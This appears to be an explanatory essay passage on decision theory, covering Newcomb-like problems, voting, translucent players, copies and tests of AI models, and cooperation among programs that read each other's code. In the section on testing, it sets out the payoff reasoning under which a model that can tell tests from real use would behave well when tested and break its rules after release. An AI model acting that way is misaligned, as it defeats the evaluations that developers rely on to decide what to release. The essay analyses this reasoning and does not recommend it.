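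There is little evidence on how large x − y is between real people. Experimenters have had identical and fraternal twins play the prisoner's dilemma, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, twins cooperate more than strangers do. But nothing suggests that they cooperate because each treats the other as a replica, and affection would explain the result just as well.

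### People who read each other

Soares, who co-wrote the long FDT paper, argued in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014), a post on his blog Minding Our Way, that most decisions involving other people are Newcomb-like. People form an impression of a stranger almost at once, sometimes before the stranger speaks, and they notice flickers of emotion that the other person can't control. They seldom hire someone, choose a roommate or make a business deal before getting to know the person. When Soares needed half a dozen team leads at Google to approve a project, he pitched it to each of them differently, based on what he thought would appeal to that person. He says this put the team leads in Newcomb-like scenarios.

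One of his examples is a job interview. A candidate who comes in looking confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether he then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who comes in looking shy doesn't get it, and if he then acts boldly the interviewer laughs at him, which is as bad as losing $10. Candidates look confident if they know they will act boldly and shy if they know they will act timidly. During the interview, a CDT candidate reasons that he has already made his first impression, so boldness can only get him laughed at. He acts timidly, and because he knew he would, he came in looking shy and doesn't get the job. Boldness has the higher conditional expectation even if first impressions match later behaviour barely more than half the time.

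Soares counts a situation as Newcomb-like whenever other people act on information that correlates with what the agent will decide. He acknowledges that the theories agree in some of these situations. The other person's forecast often affects the payoffs too little to matter. For instance, a team lead who hears a tailored pitch may have good reason to approve the project under any theory. Soares also grants that a CDT candidate who expected the interview would commit to being bold, a reply that a later section discusses.

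### Voting

Elections involve far more people, and some of them are bound to think alike. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* begins with an election in which Kang has 50,220 votes and Kodos has 50,833. A CDT agent who prefers Kang works out that Kang would still lose with her vote, so she stays at home if voting is any trouble. An FDT agent asks what would happen if everyone who decides the way she does reached the same answer. If 614 of Kang's supporters, including her, stayed at home for the same reason, their votes would have won Kang the election.

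But Kodos's supporters can reason this way too. If the argument brings equal numbers from both sides to the polls, the margin stays the same. The FDT agent therefore needs a large group of people who share her preference and her way of deciding, and they must outnumber the Kodos supporters who decide the same way.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has suggested that many people treat their own vote as evidence of how others will vote. He cites a survey about a 1992 Canadian referendum, in which students who planned to vote Yes expected a larger Yes vote than students who planned to vote No. *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), a blog post arguing that Newcomb problems never happen, includes Bermúdez's reply that the students may have planned to vote Yes because they expected Yes to win. Bermúdez also doubts that each voter, taken alone, would do better to stay at home, because people vote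 out of loyalty and obligation as well as to affect the result.

Even if Ahmed is right about the students, the correlation he describes would matter more to an EDT agent than to an FDT agent. People who have the same income or read the same newspaper may vote alike without using similar decision procedures.

### Redescribing the problem

In the talk abstract *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, Briggs argues that real cases in which the theories disagree are rare, and that we can often handle them by changing other parts of the problem description, without settling which theory is right. Bermúdez's remark about loyalty redescribes a case in this way. Under CDT, too, a citizen who values doing her duty more than a free hour should vote.

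Whether EDT and CDT give different advice also depends on what the agent already knows. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays, Gallow finds it natural to think that voters face Newcomb's problem at each election and Calvinists face it at each temptation. A Calvinist believes that God settled long ago who is going to heaven, so resisting temptation can't save her, but it is a good sign. Gallow explains that Bermúdez disagrees because, in realistic cases, the agent can find out whatever is readily available about the prediction before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about it, and EDT gives the same advice as CDT. For example, the Calvinist may already know how devout she is and how strongly she is tempted, in which case giving in is no further evidence about her fate.

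This makes EDT agree with CDT, but it doesn't always do the same for FDT. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see what the predictor did, and under FDT she should still leave the thousand dollars behind. Bermúdez's argument also requires that the agent can learn what the prediction was based on, but the candidate in the job interview may not know how he came across.

The blogger thiagovscoelho goes further than Bermúdez and argues that it is never rational to believe you are in a Newcomb problem, because you could know that your act will match the prediction only by knowing what you will do, which would leave you nothing to decide. That seems too strong, because an agent could have statistical evidence of a predictor's accuracy while still undecided. For example, Gallow describes a predictor who has played thousands of similar games and been right about 60% of the time, whichever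 option people chose.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

The theories differ in a case David Hume described, in which two farmers' corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one whose corn is harvested first has no selfish reason to return the favour the next day. The other foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. The case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, with a day's labour in place of the rescue. Under CDT and EDT, the first farmer should stay at home once his own corn is in, but under FDT he should help if his neighbour's decision depended on a good enough model of how he would choose.

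Real neighbours, however, have another harvest next year. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each round there is a chance w that they will play again. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Continuing to cooperate is worth 3 / (1 − w) on average, and defecting now is worth 5 + w / (1 − w), so cooperating is better if w is more than one half. A CDT agent will then cooperate because defecting would cause the other player to stop cooperating, even if there is no correlation between their ways of thinking. Reputation extends the same incentive to strangers, since people who hear about a betrayal can refuse to deal with the betrayer.

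Soares acknowledges that people may have a sense of honour and care about their reputation because humans once lived in small tribes and dealt with the same individuals repeatedly. But he says these habits also serve people well in one-off encounters. If so, people already get much of the benefit without following FDT, and FDT gives them less of a practical advantage.

### Prediction from cues

FDT may give the same recommendation as CDT even when someone really does predict a one-off choice. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't need to model the agent's reasoning. She might know only where the agent is from, and that Scots tend to one-box while the English tend to two-box. She might rely on how the agent has behaved before, or paint the transparent box his favourite colour and expect him to find it hard to leave behind. If the prize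 is large enough, such a predictor only has to beat chance to create a Newcomb problem. But on the most natural reading of FDT, her forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so FDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT therefore gives the "wrong" answer in most versions of the problem that is supposed to motivate it. Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in these cases, which fits what Levinstein and Soares say about the predictor who looks only at eye colour. The suggestion is also sensible, since a Scottish agent gets the million because other Scots one-box, whatever her own decision theory. An EDT agent who knows her own nationality, and knows that the predictor went by nationality, will take both boxes too. But if FDT's defenders accept two-boxing here, FDT has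 no advantage against this type of predictor.

Past conduct is a less clear case than nationality. If the agent kept her past promises because she was running the same decision procedure she is running now, her record and her present choice both depend on that procedure's output. Under FDT, a forecast based on her record could then count much like a forecast based on a model of her. But if she kept her promises because she feared being caught, and nobody is watching this time, her record is weak evidence of what she will do.

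MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a cue and a model. If a physical condition makes people more likely to one-box and also, through some mechanical process, puts money in the opaque box, an FDT agent ignores that correlation and takes both boxes. A person could instead examine the agent for the condition and fill the box if she finds it. If FDT recommends one-boxing in this case, its advice must change at some point as the examiner gradually becomes more sophisticated, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny difference could matter so much. A defender of FDT could answer that detecting a condition isn't the same as modelling someone's reasoning, so the agent should take both boxes in either case. But that would leave even fewer cases in which FDT might do better.

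Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem* lists monetary policy among the realistic candidates, and it may come closer to what FDT needs. Firms that set wages and prices according to what they expect the central bank to do may well try to reconstruct the bank's reasoning. But a central bank makes such decisions repeatedly, so it has reason to care about its reputation under CDT too.

### Translucent players

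The philosopher David Gauthier calls an agent transparent if others can see its intentions completely. People aren't transparent, but we predict one another well enough to count as "translucent". Gauthier asked whether a translucent agent benefits from adopting a cooperative disposition, which a later section examines. Game theorists have since worked out how transparent an agent must be before it benefits from cooperating.

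Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe two firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a much larger amount L. Each firm has to discuss the decision with its board, and there is a chance e that the decision leaks. If a firm believes that its rival would respond to a leaked plan to sue by suing as well, it should hold back when

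e × L > r

If suing is worth $1 million and being sued costs $20 million, a leak probability above 5% is enough to keep the peace.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs the agent c and gives the other player b. The agent believes that the other player will cooperate with probability β, but that if she herself switches to defecting, the other will notice with probability α and defect too. Cooperating is worth βb − c and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, so she should cooperate if and only if

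αβb > c

This is the earlier condition on x − y, with x = β and y = (1 − α)β. If b is twice c and the agent expects 80% of people to cooperate, the condition holds only if others notice her defection more than 62.5% of the time. If b is ten times c, the threshold falls to 12.5%.

The algebra is the same, but the correlation has a different source. In the boardroom example, the firm's decision causes the leak and the leak causes the rival to respond, so a CDT agent deciding what to tell the board would take that response into account. The theories differ only if what leaks is a fact about the agent already settled when she chooses, like the shy candidate's demeanour.

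Capraro and Halpern use translucency to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where players can't see each other's faces. They think people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory. This would account for an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. EDT would also explain the difference, since your choice is no longer evidence about a move you have already seen. Neither explanation implies that other players could actually read them. Capraro and Halpern cite research in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and they say nobody has yet measured how translucent people believe they are.

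Organisations may be more transparent than individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of firms and countries that have to deliberate in public before they act. A program that others can copy or inspect could be more transparent still.

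## Do AI systems face such cases more often than people?

Defenders of FDT expect AI systems to meet Newcomb-like problems more often than people do, because others can copy, test and read software. Their argument is strongest for copies. Prediction and code-reading can also produce such problems, but under narrower conditions than one might expect.

### Copies of the same model

Most current AI agents run on large language models, programs that learn from text to predict what comes next. To serve many users at once, a company loads the same weights onto many machines. In a 2024 statement reposted on Simon Willison's blog, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that tens of thousands of identical servers were loading the same unchanging file to run the company's model Claude. Each conversation or task is a separate "instance" of the model.

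Instances with the same weights can still behave differently. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software then usually picks one at random. Suppose two instances receive the same prompt in a prisoner's dilemma and each cooperates with probability p. If their random draws are independent, the match probability is

p² + (1 − p)²

This is 82% when p is 0.9, but only 50% when p is 0.5.

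As with the cooperative strangers in the previous section, a high match probability isn't enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. If an EDT agent knows how often the model cooperates, its own choice gives it no further evidence about what the other instance will do. But suppose it thinks the model cooperates either 95% or 5% of the time, with both equally likely. The other instance will then cooperate with probability 90.5% if the agent cooperates and 9.5% if it defects. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the EDT agent should cooperate.

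An FDT agent instead asks what p should be. Both instances will have the same p, so with those payoffs each gets an average of

1 + 3p − p²

This average rises from 1 when p is 0 to 3 when p is 1. If random slips kept p at 0.9, it would still be 2.89, so a little randomness in the final answer lowers it only slightly. But the software also draws at random while the model is reasoning. An early word can lead one instance into an argument that the other never considers, and the two may then reach different conclusions even if neither slips in its final answer.

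Instances also tend to have different prompts. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* tested the effect of this in November 2026, using 320 instances of one Claude model. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, forty out of forty instances answered 37. When asked for a number that few other instances would give, most looked for a source of randomness, and 18 of forty answered 60 because they had all used the same session identifier. Any two of those forty had about a 20% chance of both answering 60, whereas two rolls of a hundred-sided die match 1% of the time. When each instance had something private to work from, such as its own token or a shuffled list, their answers matched about as often as dice rolls would.

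The private inputs changed the answers, but the instances still used much the same method. UDT would recommend that method to copies that need to divide up work. In a prisoner's dilemma, a customer's name is less likely to affect the decision, so copies may make the same choice even when their prompts differ in details like this. They are less likely to do so if one customer has asked its agent to be ruthless and the other has asked for fairness, or if one instance has a record of the other side cheating last time.

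Copies are in a prisoner's dilemma only if they have conflicting aims. Many instances work together for one customer and share a goal, but others act for customers who want different things. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should behave, covers both cases. Claude may direct other instances as assistants, or negotiate for one person against an agent, possibly another Claude, that represents someone else. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as a crucial part of the training process.

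Anthropic also writes there that Claude's decisions are "more like *policies* than individual choices", because many people send it similar messages. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and look for the best way to respond to all of them. It warns that errors can repeat across conversations.

A CDT agent would usually follow this advice too, even though it sounds updateless. An instance that doesn't know who sent a message should choose the response with the best average result over the people who might have sent it, even if it thinks only about its own conversation. The theories can recommend different responses when the effects of different conversations interact. For example, if 1,000 instances all recommend the same small restaurant for tonight, most of their users won't get a table.

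### Models that are similar but not identical

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, changes a model's weights, so a fine-tuned model is no longer a copy of the original. According to Anthropic, each successive version of Claude reflects a slightly different approach to character training and many other fine-tuning decisions. Models from the same developer still share some tendencies. Anthropic reports that when researchers made models choose between competing values, the choices clustered by developer for some values but not for others.

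Models from different developers can also agree surprisingly often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. If each question has four options, two models that choose wrong answers at random will agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

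Much of this agreement may come from how difficult the questions are. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) compared models on 27,842 questions and found a median agreement of 0.498, where 0 is the level expected by chance. After he adjusted for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. Two models can both fail a hard question without reasoning alike. Neither study measured strategic choices, but the same caution applies to them. If two unrelated models cooperate because the prompt makes cooperation look attractive, neither model's choice depends on how the other decides.

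### Testing as prediction

Developers can predict a model's behaviour more reliably than most people could predict a stranger's, because they can run the model many times. If it behaves well in 1,000 independent runs of one test, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in that situation less than about 0.3% of the time. Developers test a model in many situations before releasing it, and the results influence whether they release it and with what restrictions.

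Such a test plays the part of the simulation in Lewis's version of Newcomb's problem, with release in place of the million dollars. But it separates CDT from FDT less often than this comparison suggests. Suppose a model values being released at V and could gain g by breaking its rules after release. If it can't tell a test from real use, it has to consider that its conduct now may cause the release. Let q be the probability it gives to being in the test. A CDT agent behaves well when

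q × V > (1 − q) × g

If V is a thousand times g, q only has to exceed about 0.1%. This assumes the instance in the test cares about what happens after release. If it cared only about its own run, CDT would give it no such reason to behave well.

If the model can tell tests from real use, it could behave well in tests and badly in real use, and the developer's forecast would depend only on its behavior in tests. Under FDT, too, it should then take the gain, unless the developer can find out some other way how it behaves when it knows the test is over. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested or observed. If training achieves that, tests will predict Claude's later conduct whichever decision theory it follows.

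Tests are also less informative about situations that merely resemble them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve versions of language models from six developers behaved in nine sets of tests. One set recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. Blandfort and Pawar then compared ways of predicting which conditions would produce the highest rates. When they ran the models on new scenarios written from a description of the original ones, the average correlation with the original results was only 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was much higher, at 0.56, in tests of harmful behaviour by autonomous agents.

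### How well can models predict each other?

An agent that wants to predict another often can't run it in the same situation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that in most practical settings agents have only partial access to each other. One agent might be able to query the other's model without seeing its weights, or might know only that they belong to the same model family. A company that knows which commercial model a rival uses can buy access to it and rehearse a negotiation, but it won't know the private instructions the rival has given the model.

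An agent could also just ask the other what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar found that this works badly:

| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own answer, given its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's own answer, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
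| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The most capable models in the study were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not at identifying their own tendencies. Models also reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a typical AI agent. Training a model on its own record improved some of its predictions, but also changed the behaviour the model was predicting.

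The best forecast in the table was made without consulting the model. Like MacAskill's predictor who knows only that the agent is Scottish, it gives an FDT agent no reason to one-box. The forecast is also unreliable where models differ most. Its correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but −0.09 in one set of tests about whether agents break a company's policies. These figures measure how well a forecast ranks situations, so they don't directly give a match probability for a single choice.

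Researchers disagree about whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider couldn't learn. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues in which fine-tuned models predicted their own outputs better than other models could. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such advantage in two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When both were trained on the same records of one model's behaviour, the other model predicted that behaviour as well as the model itself did. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict it more than explanations from a different family of models do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed.

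*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses one proposed explanation, which is that models are better at predicting models more similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. If so, the best predictor of an AI agent, apart from the agent itself, will often be a copy or a closely related model. FDT also treats a copy's forecast as depending on the agent's choice.

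### Reading code

An agent that can read another's program may be able to work out what that program will do without running it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this ability with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 short programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Given only a program's source code, a language model had to say whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the programs to find the right answers.

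Many of the programs have revealing names and comments, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also made a masked version without comments or the original class names, and an obfuscated version in which every name was a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time on the masked programs and 84.2% on the obfuscated ones. Asking models to reason step by step helped a great deal, raising the accuracy of one small model, Mistral Small, from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original programs. Models made more mistakes on programs that use randomness, no doubt partly because the output of such programs can't be predicted with certainty. Newer models have since replaced o4-mini and the others in the study, and would probably do better.

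But most AI agents aren't short programs. An agent may have a few thousand lines of ordinary code, but it makes its important decisions by sending text to a language model with billions of weights. Nobody can yet prove from those weights whether the model will cooperate, and developers often keep the weights secret.

AI systems have recently made some progress in interpreting weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports several examples that Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his collaborators described in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out from the weights alone that a small network had learned to play Pong. It also repaired a known fault in a small language model by editing the model's weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. But these networks were thousands of times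 smaller than GPT-6 Astra, and a full understanding of the most capable models is still a long way off. Recognising that a network plays Pong is also much easier than proving that it will never make a particular move.

### Checking which code is running

Reading another party's program is useful only if that party runs it. A defector could show a cooperative program but run a different one, and collect 5 instead of 3 in the textbook game. Clinton's statement about Claude's servers has the same limitation, because it may well be true but customers can't verify it themselves.

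Remote attestation removes some of the need for trust. As the software loads, a special processor computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip. Another party can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the code it has read. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell such processors.

Attestation is less secure against the machine's owner, who often has the most to gain from a false fingerprint. Researchers with physical access to such processors have extracted the secret keys. Even a genuine fingerprint covers only what the processor measured, which may not include the agent's private instructions. It doesn't show how a neural network will behave or guarantee that the owner will carry out the agent's decision.

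Attestation may be more helpful for recognising copies. Two companies could each attest to the fingerprint of their agent's weights and prompt. If the fingerprints matched, each company would know that the other's agent was a copy of its own, even though neither had revealed the weights or could interpret them. An agent could then skip the difficult step of analysing its counterpart and ask only what it would do in the other's position.

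### When do two systems compute the same function?

FDT's advice depends on which systems run the agent's decision function, and MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is often no fact about that. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country too, the second calculator works out the sum and then negates it. If it means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks which description is right depends on how people interpret the display, and that the same is true of an agent and a predictor's simulation of it.

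He adds that, on most accounts of computation, one physical process runs many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match an agent's decision function under some strange interpretation. Under FDT, the agent would then have to consider a world in which both its choice and the economy were different.

The objection matters little when the two systems are exact copies. If two instances have the same weights and prompt, and the word "cooperate" has the same effect when either produces it, any sensible interpretation will treat them alike. A defender of FDT still needs a rule that excludes the strange interpretations, but doesn't need it to decide what these copies should do.

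A related problem is that FDT asks agents to reason about logical impossibilities. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek, who favours CDT, argues that most agents can avoid this. The supposition that "my decision function" returned something else is impossible only if the phrase names the particular function the agent runs. If it means "whichever function I run", the agent is imagining an ordinary possibility in which it runs a different function. Kocurek thinks this second reading is enough to produce FDT's usual advice in Newcomb's problem.

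An agent needs to reason about impossible hypotheticals only if it is certain which function it runs. People rarely are, but Kocurek suggests that an AI system with access to its own source code might be certain. Such an agent could treat the impossible supposition as a change in what its words mean, then ask what else would be true under the new interpretation. It might also learn from experience which ways of handling these suppositions produce the best results. Kocurek concedes that context determines which reinterpretations are reasonable, so this method is not a complete theory.

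In this respect, today's language models are more like people than like Kocurek's self-reading agent. They are poor at predicting their own behaviour, and even with access to their own weights, they wouldn't know which function those weights compute. So they can use the ordinary reading, but it doesn't determine what to do when two models are similar but not identical.

Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base model and the resulting agents meet in a prisoner's dilemma. One agent evaluates what would happen if whichever function it runs returned "defect". Its function might have been different because the base model had learned something different, in which case the other agent would probably defect too. Or it might have been different because the company had fine-tuned this agent differently, which would not affect the other agent. Kocurek's reading allows either supposition, and they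 can lead to opposite advice.

To see how much depends on this, let s be the probability that the other agent's choice depends on the same reasoning, and let f be the chance that it cooperates if not. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an FDT agent should cooperate when

2s > (1 − s)(1 + f)

The agent should cooperate if s is above one half and defect if s is below one third, whatever f is. For exact copies with the same prompt, s is close to 1. For the two fine-tuned agents, s depends on how finely we describe their reasoning. Both may follow the argument "we are alike, so we should cooperate", even though their internal calculations differ at every step. FDT has no rule for choosing the level of description, so MacAskill's objection is a serious one here.

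## What happens when programs can read each other's code?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of making a move. Each program receives the other's source code and returns a move for its player. In an ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting always gains, because the switch doesn't change what the other player does. In a program game, switching can change the other player's move, because the other program may read the new code and respond to it. The other program then acts as a kind of predictor, and mutual cooperation can be stable.

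### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from an old idea of John von Neumann's: a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He imagined two programmers who must each decide whether to open their disk space to the public. Both would rather share than have nobody share, but each would most like to keep their own space while the other shares. Each of them could submit a program with this rule:

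If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, the files match and both programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most P instead of R. Neither player gains by changing only their own program, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the larger game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium.

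Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that program equilibria can produce any combination of strategies, possibly randomised, that gives every player at least the payoff the others could hold them down to. This works because the programs can punish anyone who submits different code. Even unfair combinations qualify. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates a third of the time, the first averages 1, no better than mutual defection, and the second averages 4.33. Neither gains by switching programs, so this is an equilibrium.

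The rule that checks for an exact copy is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a trivial change to one program, such as adding a comment, would make the other defect. If two programmers wrote the same rule in different languages, their programs would defect against each other. The programmers could agree on a list of acceptable programs, but then people would have to decide which programs deserve cooperation.

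### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program would check what the other program does, not how its author wrote it. It could do this by running the other program, but if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use mathematical proof instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about what programs do. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

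Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, though the reason is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if the axioms can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", they can also prove P itself.

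Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and so would cooperate, making P true. This argument relies only on the two programs' source code, so the axioms are enough to prove that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The proof of P may seem to come from nowhere. It depends on a sentence that refers to itself, which Kurt Gödel showed how to write in arithmetic. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P is true". The argument then runs as follows:

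1. Suppose L has a proof. Then "if L has a proof, then P is true" has a proof, because that is what L says.
2. "L has a proof" also has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that arithmetic can describe.
3. Putting these two together gives a proof of P. And we already know that if P has a proof, P is true.
4. So if L has a proof, P is true. But that is exactly L, so we have now proved L.
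5. Since L has a proof, P is true. Written out in full, these steps are a proof of P.

FairBot avoids the infinite regress because it only has to find a finite proof, rather than work out what the other program predicts FairBot will predict, and so on.

The two programs cooperate rather than defect because they try to prove cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares a version of FairBot called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") with its mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two copies of DUPOC cooperate. By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD find a proof that both will defect, so they defect, even though CUPOD cooperates by default.

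Both programs consider only proofs up to a certain length, as any real program must. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD can't prove that an always-defecting program will defect, so it cooperates and gets the lowest payoff. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. DUPOC cooperates with itself once its limit is high enough. In the paper, the programs try every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, which would take impossibly long. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for practical theorem provers, which search more efficiently.

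Duclaux and colleagues recently solved the open problem of what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. If you swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code, you get CUPOD. In the proof system they use, the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

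FairBot is far less fragile than the program that looks for exact copies. Two versions of it cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

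They defend this ruthlessness with the example of a cold. A cold virus could in principle mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. In that sense it "cooperates" with you whatever you do, yet nobody thinks they should infect their friends in return.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write one that cooperates with every program except X. Yudkowsky and Soares had to limit their claims for FDT to fair problems for much the same reason.

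### Running the other program

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a way for programs to run each other without looping forever. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates regardless of its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with its own source code as the input, and copies the resulting move. If both players submit this program, each run can start another but has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain takes 1/ε runs on average, or 100 if ε is 1%. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate.

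The drawback is that this program sometimes cooperates with a defector. If ε is 1% and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, a program that always defects averages 1.04 against it, still much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. With these payoffs, two copies of Oesterheld's program are in equilibrium whenever ε is below one third.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Each simulation takes the place of an earlier round. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that the method doesn't extend easily to three players. Each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, and the number of simulations could grow without end.

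Players don't have to agree on a method in advance. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a program that runs its opponent and one that looks for a proof will cooperate with each other.

### Which equilibrium would competition produce?

The existence of a cooperative equilibrium doesn't mean that anyone will reach it, because mutual defection is an equilibrium too. If the other player submits a program that always defects, you can't do better than submit one yourself. Duclaux and colleagues investigated which outcome would emerge among eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1:

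| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperate |
| DefectBot | Always defect |
| TitForTatBot | Do what the opponent does against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Do the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperate only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |
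| DupocBot | Defect unless there is a proof that the opponent cooperates |
| CupodBot | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent defects |

They established what happens in each pairing by proof, not by running the programs, since the proof searches would take too long. Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Duclaux and colleagues then found all the equilibria, including those in which players choose programs at random. The equilibria fall into three groups:

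| Chance of mutual cooperation | Average payoff | Programs used |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| 61% | 1.5 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) |
| 0% | 0 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot |

Every fully cooperative equilibrium gives DupocBot a probability of at least one ninth. DefectBot could easily exploit CooperateBot on its own, and OBot can exploit TitForTatBot, but no program in the set earns more against DupocBot than DupocBot itself does.

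To see which equilibrium a population would reach, they simulated a process in which programs meet at random and those with above-average payoffs become more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 of them. DupocBot survived in every population and made up between 15% and 100% of it at the end.

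In the earlier example of logical and causal agents, the cooperators dwindled under random pairing because they couldn't identify defectors. DupocBot reads its opponent's code and refuses to cooperate with defectors.

The result depends somewhat on which programs are in the set. Removing CupodBot made no difference. But when Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, each designed to defect against one program and cooperate with all others, only 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The troll that targets DupocBot cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. Adding two more proof-based programs brought the figure back to 100%. These sets are still tiny compared with all the programs someone could write, and the equilibria hold only among the programs in the set.

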